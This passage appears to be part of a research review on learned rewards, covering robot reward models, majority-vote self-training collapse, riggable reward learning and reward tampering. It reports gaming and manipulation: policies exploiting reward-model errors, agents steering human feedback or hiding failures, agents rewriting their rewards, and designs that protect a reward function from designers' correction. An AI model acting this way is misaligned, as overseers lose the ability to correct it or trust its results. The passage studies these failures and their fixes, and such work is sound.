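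When β is large, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and the rule simplifies to

new share ≈ old share × [1 + (mean reward of the outcome − mean reward of all rollouts)/β]

As in the invented example of 100 drawer attempts, an outcome becomes more common if its mean reward is above the overall mean, which was only 0.32 here. The better the reward model is at giving fumbles low scores, the lower that mean is and the more easily a wrong-object failure exceeds it.

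*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) found the same condition for language models that agree with a user's false beliefs. Under weak optimisation, such agreement becomes more common if the learned reward is higher on average for agreeing than for correcting the user.

### Stronger optimisation

As β shrinks, small differences between the highest scores start to matter. The next table repeats the calculation for both starting policies. For the second policy, Robometer gave wrong-object failures, in which the robot opened the wrong drawer, a higher mean reward (0.70) than successes (0.63).

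| β | First policy: success | First policy: wrong object | Second policy: success | Second policy: wrong object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 17% | 14% | 23% | 17% |
| 1 | 23% | 18% | 30% | 23% |
| 0.1 | 61% | 37% | 40% | 59% |
| 0.02 | 85% | 15% | 4% | 96% |

With the second policy, success rises and then collapses, much like the curves that Gao and colleagues measured in language models. With the first policy, wrong-object failures eventually decline because successes score slightly higher. Relying on that decline would be risky, since real scores vary within each kind of outcome and strong optimisation favours the very highest scores. Among 20,992 attempts from the study of the second policy, 13 of the 16 with the highest Robometer scores were wrong-object failures.

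The collapse did occur in a smaller experiment. Luo and colleagues left the diffusion policy unchanged and trained only a selector, which picked one of 24 fixed noise patterns for the policy to start from. In one run with Robometer's reward, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64, while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. A second run gave nearly the same result. Anyone watching the success rate would have noticed the drop, as with the nut-and-peg robot in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, which never completed its task. Weaker optimisation is harder to monitor because the robot does improve at the task.

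Stopping early doesn't solve the problem either, because a shorter run would have produced fewer wrong-object failures but also a smaller gain in success. With the second policy, wrong-object failures had risen by 0.7, 2.0, 2.7 and 3.8 points after 10, 20, 30 and 40 rounds, while success had risen by 1.1, 3.1, 6.2 and 8.4 points.

The rule assumes that training can choose any mix of the old rollouts. A real policy can also learn new behaviour, and it often can't make one outcome more common without affecting others. Luo and colleagues tested the rule by reweighting the starting policy's rollouts, with β set to match the rise in reward from training. For the eight Robometer runs, the rule predicted increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 in wrong-object failures, and the measured increases were 10.0 and 10.2. For one of the other rewards, it predicted a 33-point increase in success, but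 the measured increase was 16. The rule is therefore better at predicting which outcomes will become more common than how much they will increase.

### Predictions made before training

Luo and colleagues explained the drawer results only after seeing them, so they tested the rule on the stacking task with predictions fixed before training. The starting policy tended to choose a cube by its position rather than its colour. If training made the robot favour one position, it would stack whichever cube was there. Wrong stacks would then replace correct stacks rather than fumbles, so the relevant comparison is between the scores of correct and wrong stacks.

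Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made from the second of the two positions. Its average score for stacking the almost-red decoy was 0.52 from the first position and 0.67 from the second, and its average for stacking the target was 0.55 from the first and 0.73 from the second. The team therefore predicted that wrong stacks would increase only if the decoy was in the second position and its color was always almost red.

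| Placement | Mean reward, correct stacks | Mean reward, wrong stacks | Predicted increase in wrong stacks? | Wrong stacks, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target first, almost-red decoy second | 0.55 | 0.67 | Yes | 20% → 69% |
| Target second, almost-red decoy first | 0.73 | 0.52 | No | 18% → 0% |
| Target first, decoy second and either colour | 0.67 | 0.45 | No | 18% → 0% |

All three predictions were correct. In the two placements without amplification, training with Robometer raised the success rate above 80%, so the same reward model can work well or badly depending on where the cubes are placed. Training on the true outcome eliminated wrong stacks in all three placements.

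These results also show that applying the rule takes some judgement. In every placement, wrong stacks scored above the average of all attempts, which was between 0.30 and 0.34. A team that used the drawer comparison here would have predicted amplification in all three placements and been wrong in two. The third placement also required deciding which decoys to count. It looked dangerous if only the almost-red decoy was considered, but the policy chose one position for both colours, and stacks of the blue decoy scored only 0.17.

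### A check before training

Luo and colleagues turn the rule into a check that a team can run before it trains anything:

1. Run the starting policy once on the test set.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score the attempts with the reward model.
4. Compare the mean reward of the wrong-object failures with that of the attempts they would replace. If it is higher, expect training to make them more common.

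The check took between 120 and 512 attempts, whereas each training run used 5,040. It gave the right answer in all nine combinations of task, starting policy and reward tested, five with amplification and four without. Seven of the nine predictions were made before the training. That is a good record, but the nine cases share two tasks and a small number of starting policies, so they are weaker evidence than nine independent tests would be.

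The selector experiments used two reward models and two training algorithms. Wrong-object failures clearly increased in 11 of the 20 runs. In the 26 settings where the team could apply the rule, the rule's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the measured changes in wrong-object failures. These weren't pure forecasts, because they again used an optimisation strength taken from the training results.

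The check can also work with real video. People had labelled the physical arm's trials, and Luo and colleagues later used Robometer to score the starting policy's videos. The wrong-object failures averaged 0.59, compared with 0.10 across all trials. These scores would have been enough to predict the problem without access to a simulator's state.

### Scoring the attempt with the other objects put back

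As an alternative to a reward that fails the check, Luo and colleagues trained a small classifier on 384 simulated drawer attempts with correct outcome labels. When the second starting policy trained on the classifier's output, success rose by 15.8 points and wrong-object failures did not increase. Multiplying the classifier's output by Robometer's score gave practically the same result, so Robometer added nothing measurable to the classifier.

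The other repair needs no labels. After each attempt, a program loads the simulator states for the eight frames that Robometer takes as input. It returns every object that the instruction doesn't name to its original position, re-renders the frames and gives them to the unchanged Robometer. If the robot opened the upper drawer, the new frames show that drawer as it was at the start and the middle drawer still shut.

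On the starting policy's attempts, this lowered the mean reward for wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall mean of 0.27. The mean reward for successes barely changed, at 0.61. With these figures and a β of 1, the reweighting rule gives rates of about 24% for success and 13% for wrong-object failure.

The training results matched the prediction. In three drawer runs, success rose by 14.1 percentage points and wrong-object failures rose by 1.9, about the same as with the simulator's completion signal. In the stacking placement where wrong stacks had risen to 69%, the rate fell to zero and success rose from 19% to 82%. The drawer policies also did well on the physical arm, with 18.3% success and 10.8% wrong-object failures.

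Re-rendering the frames without moving anything back did not help, so the improvement came from resetting the objects. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved by more than 1 mm, failed badly on the drawer task. In 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes, the robot had nudged another drawer at least that far. Training on the simpler rule cut successes to 25 out of 512.

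The re-rendered frames also hide side effects. If a robot opens both the middle and upper drawers, it gets the same picture, and so the same reward, as if it had opened only the middle one. The share of attempts that opened the upper drawer still rose by 4.7 points, much as it did in the control runs. The method also needs a list of the objects an instruction involves, which is easy to write for "open the middle drawer" but harder for "tidy the kitchen". It also needs a simulator that can restore past states, so a robot practising in a real kitchen can't use it. A policy trained this way in simulation can still run on a real arm.

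The pre-training check has a different limitation, which is that it only catches mistakes someone has already defined. Luo and colleagues knew to look for the upper drawer. If the robot had also been damaging the handle, those attempts would have been mixed in with the successes and failures, and comparing mean rewards would not have revealed them. The check also misses any mistake that the starting policy never makes but training later produces, because there is no mean reward to compare. How common the problem is outside these experiments is unclear, since they used two simulated tasks, each with its own small policy, and only the drawer task on a physical arm.

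## Language models that grade their own answers

Language models offer the clearest experiments on loops in which the learner grades itself, because maths problems have reference answers. Researchers can withhold these answers from the model during training and then compare them with the model's own grades. With a robot, someone usually has to inspect the result to find out whether it succeeded. In the language-model experiments, every update to the learner also changes the grader, whereas Luo and colleagues froze their reward models and the SIMA Team used a separate model as scorer.

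### A model that judges its own replies

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues had Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, write several replies to an instruction and then grade them in response to a second prompt. A program used the grades to pair better replies with worse ones. They then trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, which makes the better reply more likely relative to the worse one.

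After three rounds, the model outperformed Claude 2, Gemini Pro and a 2023 version of GPT-4 on the AlpacaEval 2.0 leaderboard. Yuan and colleagues report that it also became better at grading. But AlpacaEval uses a language model as its judge, so some of the gain may come from learning to write answers that language models rate highly. Maths is a stricter test, and *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) notes that such methods did poorly on it. A later version of Yuan and colleagues' method also has the model evaluate its own judgements, but this extra check still comes from the same model.

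### Rewarding the most common answer

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the grade with a vote among the model's own answers. The model attempts each problem 64 times, and the most common final answer becomes the label. A solution gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 otherwise. *TTRL* trains the model on the test problems themselves, without their reference answers.

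Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open maths model, improved from 12.9% to 40.2% accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, an easier set. Its accuracy fell slightly on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 29.1% to 27.7%.

This reward fails the influence test because the same answer to the same problem earns 1 if the model gives it often and 0 if the model gives it rarely.

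A small example shows when voting should help. Suppose that on questions of type A, the model gives the correct answer 60% of the time. On questions of type B, it gives one particular wrong answer 55% of the time and the correct answer 45% of the time. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, apply the exponential reweighting rule to voting. If the leading answer has probability p, its new probability after full optimisation against the current vote is

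p′ = p exp(1/β) / [p exp(1/β) + 1 − p]

With exp(1/β) set to 2, each round doubles the odds of the leading answer. The table assumes that the vote always picks the model's most common answer.

| Round | Accuracy, type A | Accuracy, type B | Average accuracy, 80% type A | Average accuracy, half type A | Average reward, half type A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 45% | 57% | 52.5% | 57.5% |
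| 1 | 75% | 29% | 65.8% | 52.0% | 73.0% |
| 2 | 86% | 17% | 72.0% | 51.3% | 84.4% |
| 4 | 96% | 5% | 77.8% | 50.4% | 95.6% |
| Limit | 100% | 0% | 80% | 50% | 100% |

When half the questions are type B, the reward rises towards its maximum while accuracy falls. As training continues, accuracy approaches the share of questions for which the model's most common answer before training was correct. Training raises accuracy in this example only if more than about 53% of the questions are type A.

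A real vote can also go wrong by chance, a second source of error that *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes from a wrong most-common answer. With 64 samples, the correct answer to a type B question would still win about one vote in five. But this doesn't reverse the trend. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, shows that with two possible answers, three samples and a basic learning rule, the average push on an answer's log-odds is proportional to

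F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

This is 0.048 when the correct answer has a probability of 60% and −0.025 when it has 45%. It is almost zero when the probability is near 0% or 100%, so the model stops changing its answer.

When He and colleagues trained a model on each of 25 problems separately, with its confidence as the reward, only three answers changed between right and wrong. On the other 22 problems, training strengthened whatever preference the model already had.

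However, the model that Zuo and colleagues trained exceeded the limit in the table. Its average accuracy on MATH-500 was higher than the 66.4% accuracy of the starting model's majority answers. Training on some questions must therefore have improved the answers to others, an effect the example leaves out.

### Early gains and collapse

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) tested how long majority voting keeps working as a reward. At each step, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote 32 solutions to each of 16 problems and was rewarded for answers that matched the majority. A control model trained on the reference answers instead. The three training sets were 12,000 problems from MATH, 919 older AIME problems, and DAPO, a harder collection of 17,398 problems. The team measured accuracy on competition problems that were in none of these sets.

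On MATH and AIME, voting matched the best accuracy of training on the reference answers, within statistical error. It roughly doubled the starting model's accuracy with each of the three sets. On DAPO, accuracy at first rose about as fast as with the reference answers, but peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about 75% of the control model's eventual accuracy. It then collapsed, while the control model kept improving. Training on MATH for more than two passes through the data also ended in collapse.

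The reward jumped just as accuracy fell. After 1,200 steps on DAPO, the model answered every problem with incoherent text and the number 1. A model that always gives the same answer always agrees with itself, so it earns the maximum reward whatever the question is.

He and colleagues found a similar rise and fall with five rewards based on a model's agreement or confidence. Rewarding the probability of the whole solution made solutions very short, because each extra word lowers that probability. Rewarding low average uncertainty led to repetitive text. With voting, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, even with the most stable settings the team could find.

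### One answer for every question

Wrong majorities can't fully explain this collapse, in which the model answers 1 to every question. In the example, the model converges on a different wrong answer to each type B question and does well on type A questions.

Whether training collapses seems to depend on the number of problems. In experiments by He and colleagues, a smaller model trained for 600 steps remained stable with 32 or 128 problems from DAPO but collapsed with 512 or more. Shafayat and colleagues likewise saw no collapse when they trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. This may be why Zuo and colleagues, who trained on small test sets, got such good results.

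Ding's explanation is that each problem in a large set provides only a small part of the training signal, so the model takes longer to settle on an answer to it. Meanwhile, rewards from all the problems can strengthen a general preference, such as one for the number 1. The more problems there are, the longer this preference can grow before the individual answers become fixed.

In Ding's simplified model, each problem has two possible answers, and half the problems lean each way. Collapse begins at roughly

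N = 2.6 / (λ² ln[F\*/F])

problems. Here λ is the strength of the shared preference's effect on each answer, F is the push defined above at the model's starting confidence, and F\* is its highest possible value, about 0.096. If λ is 0.1 (an invented value), a model that starts at 60% confidence can train on about 370 problems before it collapses, and one that starts at 70% can train on about 1,900. Above 79%, a small shared preference shrinks instead of growing.

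Ding also trained a small neural network. Removing the shared direction from the network prevented collapse, and restoring that direction caused collapse, which is good evidence for the mechanism. The theory was less useful for forecasting. It could rank training runs by risk, but its yes-or-no predictions were no more accurate than always predicting collapse.

### Do wrong votes cancel out?

Shared parameters can also limit the harm from wrong labels. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) compared the update that voting would produce from a batch of problems with the update from the reference answers. In all five models, the two updates pointed in the same direction on average, after correction for the noise from a limited number of problems. A problem's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. A wrong label therefore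 does little harm unless many wrong labels push the model the same way.

Random errors show why. Suppose a program flips each correct reward r, which is 0 or 1, with probability ε. The expected reward is then

(1 − ε)r + ε(1 − r) = ε + (1 − 2ε)r

The first ε is the same for every solution, so it cancels when the training method subtracts the average reward. With 30% of the rewards flipped, the expected update points in the same direction as it would with no rewards flipped, but is 40% as large.

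Wilson and colleagues then flipped the rewards for the longest correct solutions and the shortest wrong ones. They measured the match between directions with the cosine, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. Flipping 20% of the rewards this way lowered the cosine to 0.29, and flipping about 30% lowered it to −0.13.

This helps explain how a model can improve on problems whose majority answer is wrong. During a short training run with voting, the majority answer became correct on 13 of 66 such problems outside the training set. He and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems they chose because the majority answer was nearly always wrong, and the model still improved on other tests.

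But voting helped less than the reference answers did. After 20 steps, the share of MATH-500 problems with a correct majority had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with voting and to 84.5% with the reference answers. The errors at different steps also pointed slightly in the same direction, with an average cosine of 0.03, compared with 0.40 for the updates from the reference answers. Over hundreds of steps, the shared part of the errors could build up and cause the collapse that others observed, but these runs were too short to tell.

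### Attempts to prevent the collapse

Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies. The first was to stop training early, using reference answers for 1% of DAPO (about 174 problems) to find when accuracy peaked. This worked well because accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on all the test sets.

The second was to take all the votes before training and keep the resulting labels fixed. Training then remained stable and reached about the same accuracy as with fresh votes. Unlike the frozen Atari reward model, a stored answer to a maths problem can be used to grade any later solution, and an answer of 1 is rewarded only if the label is 1. But the stored labels keep the starting model's mistakes. Wilson and colleagues found that such labels were nearly as accurate as fresh ones but reproduced much less of the update that the reference answers produce.

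The third remedy was to train only on the easiest third of DAPO. The model didn't collapse during three passes through the data, and it was about as accurate as a model trained on all of DAPO with reference answers. The researchers could select the easy problems without reference answers, by how many of the model's solutions agreed. They warn that longer training might still cause collapse.

Newer methods check whether correct answers are disappearing from the vote, or compare votes on related versions of a question. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, concludes that such safeguards reduce the problem but that the reward still depends on the model's own answers. As of late 2026, voting therefore looks useful for short training on small or fairly easy problem sets, but nobody seems to have shown that it can sustain improvement indefinitely. *Tool Verification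 for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds outside evidence by checking answers with a tool, so a popular wrong answer can lose the vote.

### Problems that a computer can check

In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a model writes its own problems, but running code in Python determines the correct answers. Each problem consists of a program, an input and an output, and the model has to work out one of them from the other two. To create a problem about outputs, for example, the model writes a program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. The model then tries to predict that output and receives a reward of 1 if a check in Python shows that its prediction equals the real output.

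The model also earns a reward for writing the problem. If it solves the problem in a share s of its attempts, this reward is 1 − s, or zero if it never solves the problem. A problem that it solves once in eight attempts therefore earns 0.875. Fang and colleagues weighted robot tasks similarly, but here the success rate comes from running code, so a wrong answer counts as a failure even if the model believes it is correct.

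Two 7-billion-parameter versions improved their average maths scores by 10.9 and 15.2 points, although they had practised only on code. The method's combined average in maths and coding was 1.8 points higher than that of earlier models trained on problems written by people. The paper's term "zero data" applies only to this stage of training, because the models had already learned from large amounts of human text and code.

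In the example with two types of question, checking answers by running code would fix the problem with type B. The correct answer would earn the reward even though it is in the minority, so its probability would rise from 45% to 62% in the first round and continue towards 100%. Giving the same answer to every question would no longer earn the reward, and the model couldn't change an answer's score by giving it more often.

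The model still chooses which problems to solve, and the check does not measure whether they are useful, so a pointless puzzle earns as much reward as a useful one of the same difficulty. A correct answer also does not show that the reasoning behind it was acceptable. Zhao and colleagues report that a version based on Llama 3.1 8B occasionally wrote worrying chains of thought, and they call this an "uh-oh moment".

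He and colleagues tested a reward based on a model's check of its own answers. The models had to combine given numbers into a calculation that reached a target, then judge whether the calculation was right. Accuracy rose well above what a confidence reward achieved. One model already trained to follow instructions improved from just over 60% to more than 80%, while the less-trained version succeeded with only one of two checking prompts. He and colleagues count this as an external reward, although the model is still the grader. The method works because checking a calculation is much easier than finding one, which may not be true of judging a robot's grip from a video.

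### Which lessons apply to robots?

A robotics team could ask a reward model to judge each video many times and take the majority verdict. This would reduce random errors but could make a consistent mistake more frequent. If the model accepts a video in which the robot uses the wrong drawer 55% of the time, the majority of 101 independent judgements will accept it about 84% of the time.

The result on flipped labels is another reason to look for patterns in a reward model's errors, such as Robometer's high scores for the wrong drawer. A robot could do the equivalent of answering 1 to every question by making a movement that raises the score whatever the instruction, such as blocking the camera with its arm. Training on many tasks might make the problem worse, because the movement would earn reward on all of them. None of these studies tested this on a robot.

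Early stopping should also work for robot policies, but it would take more work. The same 174 reference answers can test every version of a maths model, whereas each new version of a robot policy has to make new attempts that a person must check. Storing labels in advance doesn't work for robots, because each attempt produces a new video that someone or something has to judge.

Some robot tasks allow an outside check. A switch inside the middle drawer could confirm that the drawer had opened, and blocking the camera would not change the switch's reading. But the switch would not detect a broken handle, and checking that a kitchen had been tidied would require many switches.

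## When the agent can influence the reward it learns

A switch inside the drawer comes close to passing the influence test, because the robot can change the reading only by moving the drawer or reaching in to press the switch. A reward learned from people is easier to influence, since the agent affects what they see and how they answer. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, work out which learning processes have this weakness. "Online" means that the agent learns its reward function while trying to maximise it, so it has a reason to influence people's feedback. They cite an algorithm that is supposed to ask a user for a secret password. Because it earns reward when the user enters the right one, it has an incentive to tell the user the password.

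### A child asks for career advice

Their main example is a child choosing between banking and medicine. The child asks one parent, whose answer determines the goal. Banking is the easier career to do well in, so the child will score 10 if the goal turns out to be "become a banker" and only 1 if it is "become a doctor".

A history h is the full record of the agent's actions and observations, such as "asked the mother, heard 'banker'". A reward function R gives every complete history a number. A reward-learning process is a rule that assigns a probability to each reward function, given a complete history:

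P(R | h)

For the child, the banker goal has probability 1 after the answer "banker" and 0 after "doctor". Learning from human comparisons also fits the definition. In that case, the history includes the clips of the agent's behaviour, and the rule covers both people's answers and the fitting of the reward model.

The process is uninfluenceable if the goal depends only on facts about the environment. Write μ for one possible environment, which here means one pair of answers that the parents would give. There must then be a rule P(R | μ), with no actions in it, that reproduces the learning process:

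P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

The sum runs over all environments, and P(μ | h) is the agent's belief about the environment after h, calculated from its prior by Bayes' rule. Such an agent can learn its goal by asking, but it can't change the goal.

A weaker condition concerns only averages. Let R̄(h) be the average of the possible reward functions after h, weighted by their probabilities. The process is unriggable if

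Σ P(h | π) R̄(h)

is the same for every policy π, and if this also holds from any point partway through a history. The agent then can't expect its goal to shift in a direction of its choosing. If the sum depends on the policy, the process is riggable.

The child's rule for learning from an answer stays the same throughout, but its properties depend on what the child believes about the parents.

| Prior belief | Chance of the banker goal after asking the mother | After asking the father | The process is |
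|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| All four pairs of answers are equally likely | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

In the first case, the parents' shared opinion is a fact about the world, and the child can learn it by asking either of them. In the third, the child can choose the career by choosing which parent to ask.

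In the second case, the child's choice of which parent to ask still helps to determine the goal, even though neither parent is more likely to recommend banking. In one possible environment, the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". If the child asks the mother and hears "banker", the banker goal is certain, so it must be the right goal in every environment that fits this answer, including this one. If the child asks the father and hears "doctor", the same reasoning makes the doctor goal right in this environment. No rule P(R | μ), which depends only on the environment, can satisfy both requirements.

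### An unriggable process can still go wrong

Armstrong and colleagues show why this matters with a game of chess. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and the agent gets a reward of 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions without swapping the sides. It would then get the reward when its opponent wins.

The process is unriggable because the agent has a 50% chance of ending up with the "white wins" reward whether or not it makes the swap. The agent still gains from the swap, since losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Suppose, for illustration, that it wins half its games when it tries to win and loses 99% of them when it tries to lose. The swap then raises its expected reward from 0.5 to 0.99. Unriggability fixes the average reward function, but the agent can still influence which reward function it gets in which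 situation.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Whatever the agent does, its beliefs about the environment average out to its prior, so the average goal depends only on P(μ) and P(R | μ), not on the policy.

The converse holds in a looser sense. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same average reward function after every history, and therefore the same best behaviour. The proof may require a larger set of environments. There are usually more possible environments than histories, which leaves enough freedom to choose a goal for each environment so that the averages match.

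The goals this produces can be strange. For the child with four equally likely pairs of answers, they are:

- both parents say "banker": 1.5 × banker goal − 0.5 × doctor goal
- both say "doctor": 1.5 × doctor goal − 0.5 × banker goal
- they disagree: an equal mix of the two goals

When the mother says "banker", the father is equally likely to agree or disagree, and the average of the first and third lines is exactly the banker goal. But when both parents recommend banking, the agent's goal penalises success in medicine, which neither parent asked for. The theorem also applies to the chess agent, so some uninfluenceable process would lead it to deliberately lose its games. A designer therefore still has to check whether the goal depends on the right facts.

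### Giving up reward under every goal

Riggable processes have a worse problem, because they can lead the agent to choose an action that is worse under every goal it could learn. Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and that asking the mother loses the child 1 point whichever goal is right. The child still asks her, because it can then get 10 − 1 = 9 points, compared with 1 point after asking the father. Asking the mother lowers the child's score under either goal, but it gets the child the easier goal.

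Armstrong and colleagues say that a policy sacrifices reward with certainty when another policy is guaranteed to earn more under every reward function the agent might learn. They prove that the best policy for an unriggable process never does this. A policy that earns more than another under each possible reward function also earns more under any mix of them, and an unriggable process gives both policies the same mix on average. The worse policy therefore can't make up the difference by steering towards an easier reward function.

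A riggable process doesn't always produce a sacrifice, but it is always one relabelling of its reward functions away from doing so. ("Relabelling" here means systematically replacing each reward function with another, and has nothing to do with relabelling rollouts.) The proof finds a point at which two actions, a and b, lead to different average goals, and then chooses new rewards like these:

| | Reward after action a | Reward after action b |
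|---|---|---|
| Goal that a leads to | 1 | 2 |
| Goal that b leads to | −1 | 0 |

Action b gives 1 more reward than action a in both rows of the table. But the agent evaluates each action under the goal that action leads to, so it values a at 1 and b at 0, and chooses a. No such table is possible if both actions lead to the same average goal, which is why the theorem holds in both directions.

### The same choice in a small gridworld

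Armstrong and colleagues also built a 4-by-3 grid with money just north of the agent's starting square and a stethoscope just south of it. The father is one step west of the start, and the mother is two steps east. The money gives a reward of 10 under the banker goal, the stethoscope gives a reward of 1 under the doctor goal, and each step subtracts 0.1. An agent that has asked neither parent gives each goal a weight of one half.

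They treated the mother's answer as the correct goal and trained the agents with Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error algorithm. "Nominal value" is what the agent expects by its own reckoning, and "true value" is what its behaviour earns under the mother's goal.

| Prior belief | What the agent learns to do | Nominal value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 |
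| Both say "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 |
| All four pairs equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 |
| The parents agree | Asks either one's answer from the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the agent can predict the mother's answer with certainty, so it could have gone straight to the money for a reward of 9.9. It wastes four steps because the banker goal becomes certain only once her answer is in the history.

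Refusing to ask, as in the second row, does far more harm. Asking the father would lead to the doctor goal and a total of 0.7. By asking neither parent, the agent keeps half of the banker goal, and the money is then worth ½ × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. Under the goal that either parent would have given it, the agent has only wasted a step. Some reward models for robots may create a similar incentive. The hindsight method of Xu and colleagues gives an attempt 0.5 when the vision-language model cannot determine the outcome and 0 when it detects a failure, so a robot that hid a failed attempt from the camera would score higher than one that showed it.

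In the third row, the agent prefers to ask the father because he is closer. It earns 9.7 or 0.7 depending on his answer, for an average of 5.2. Half the time the mother would have disagreed, and the agent then loses 0.3 for its three steps and gains nothing. The true value is therefore (5.2 − 0.3)/2 = 2.45.

### Learning what people would have said

The paper's remedy uses a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened under different circumstances. Suppose an agent has to maximise whatever reward is written on a note an hour from now, and it can write the note itself. If the instruction instead refers to the note that would have been written had nobody switched the agent on, forging a note achieves nothing, because the forgery carries no information about that other note.

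Formally, the designer picks a default policy π₀ and sets the goal in each environment to what the original learning process would have produced under it:

P(R | μ) = Σ P(h | π₀, μ) P(R | h)

The right-hand side contains the default policy but not the agent's actual one, so the new process is uninfluenceable whether or not the original was. In the gridworld, the default was to walk east to the mother. The repaired agent takes the money immediately when it knows she will say "banker", and fetches the stethoscope for 0.9 when it knows she will say "doctor". When it doesn't know, it walks to her and earns 5.0 on average, which is less than the other agent's nominal 5.2 but about twice that agent's true value.

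The repair is only as good as the default policy. A default of walking to the mother makes her the authority, while a default of walking west would have made the father the authority. The agent also needs a model of how people would have responded to actions it never took. This is easy when two parents give fixed answers, but hard when the members of a household change their minds.

A second, purely algebraic repair adds a correction to the learned reward function after each action, so that the average stays the same. Suppose the child can either settle on banking without asking or ask a parent who is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor". If not asking is the default, the repaired process turns the answer "banker" into 1.5 × banker goal − 0.5 × doctor goal, and the answer "doctor" into an equal mix of the two goals. The child can no longer rig the process, but a child who is told "doctor"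 doesn't aim only to become a doctor.

Armstrong and colleagues add that a learning process people can modify at run time will almost certainly be riggable, because people choose modifications based on what the agent has done. To avoid this, designers would have to settle much in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". Settling so much in advance conflicts with experience from Atari, where agents persistently exploited loopholes only when people had stopped correcting the reward model. Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for compromises that are almost unriggable but easier to specify and change.

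### Holtman's objection

Koen Holtman, who has worked on similar proofs, agrees with the paper about the pitfalls but thinks its mathematical approach is probably a dead end. His main example is a reward function that measures how much the human teacher smiles. A learning process that is certain to select this function whatever happens is both unriggable and uninfluenceable, but the agent still has a strong incentive to make the teacher smile by any available means, including drugs.

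This example does not contradict the theorems, which concern which reward function the agent learns, not what it does to score well on it. Smiling is a bad reward and would fail the ranking test. But the term "uninfluenceable" implies a stronger guarantee than the definition provides, because the agent can still manipulate people. Holtman suggests adding constraints that separate the teacher's state of mind from the rest of the environment.

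He also objects to placing the safety property in the agent's prior. If people can be influenced, a prior that rules this out is inaccurate, and the agent may behave dangerously or inefficiently. He would start with constraints on the real environment. His *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) presents an agent design that, according to its proofs, has its safety properties from the moment it is first switched on.

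### Tampering with the reward function or its inputs

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) studies how to remove an agent's incentive to tamper with its reward. For example, some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code through particular sequences of moves, and a capable agent could use it to set its own score. An agent might also falsify the reward function's inputs instead of changing the function itself, like a self-driving car that uses a fault in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived without moving.

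The paper analyses these cases with diagrams in which arrows show what can affect what. An agent can have an incentive to change the reward function as a means to more reward only if a chain of arrows leads from its action, through the reward function, to the reward. Such a chain does not guarantee the incentive, but without one the incentive is absent however capable the agent is.

One way to break the chain is to have the agent judge its plans by the reward function it has now. A standard agent at step k maximises

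R(s(k+1); θ(k+1)) + R(s(k+2); θ(k+2)) + …

where s is the state at each step and θ stands for the settings of the reward function at that step. Under current-reward optimisation, it maximises

R(s(k+1); θ(k)) + R(s(k+2); θ(k)) + …

Suppose the drawer robot could either open the drawer for a reward of 1 or rewrite its reward function so that a closed drawer gives a reward of 10. The standard agent values the second plan at 10, while the current-reward agent values it at 0 because its current reward function gives no reward for a closed drawer.

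The agent's later actions will follow whatever reward function it has by then, and designs differ in whether the agent accounts for this when it plans. If it does, it has a reason to protect its current reward function, even from its designers. If it instead plans as though its reward function will never change, it has no reason to prevent or cause a correction.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a gridworld in which the agent should deliver diamonds. Its reward function mistakenly rewards rocks until the agent visits a user, who corrects the error. The agent can also step on two squares that switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1.

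| Agent | Best behaviour |
|---|---|
| Standard | Sets both rewards to +1 and delivers rocks and diamonds |
| Current reward, takes later changes into account | Avoids the user and the switches, and delivers rocks |
| Current reward, ignores later changes | Neither avoids the user nor uses the switches, and delivers diamonds |
| Treats the user's correction as evidence about a fixed goal | Goes to the user at once, then delivers diamonds |
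| Counterfactual | Predicts the user's correction and delivers diamonds |

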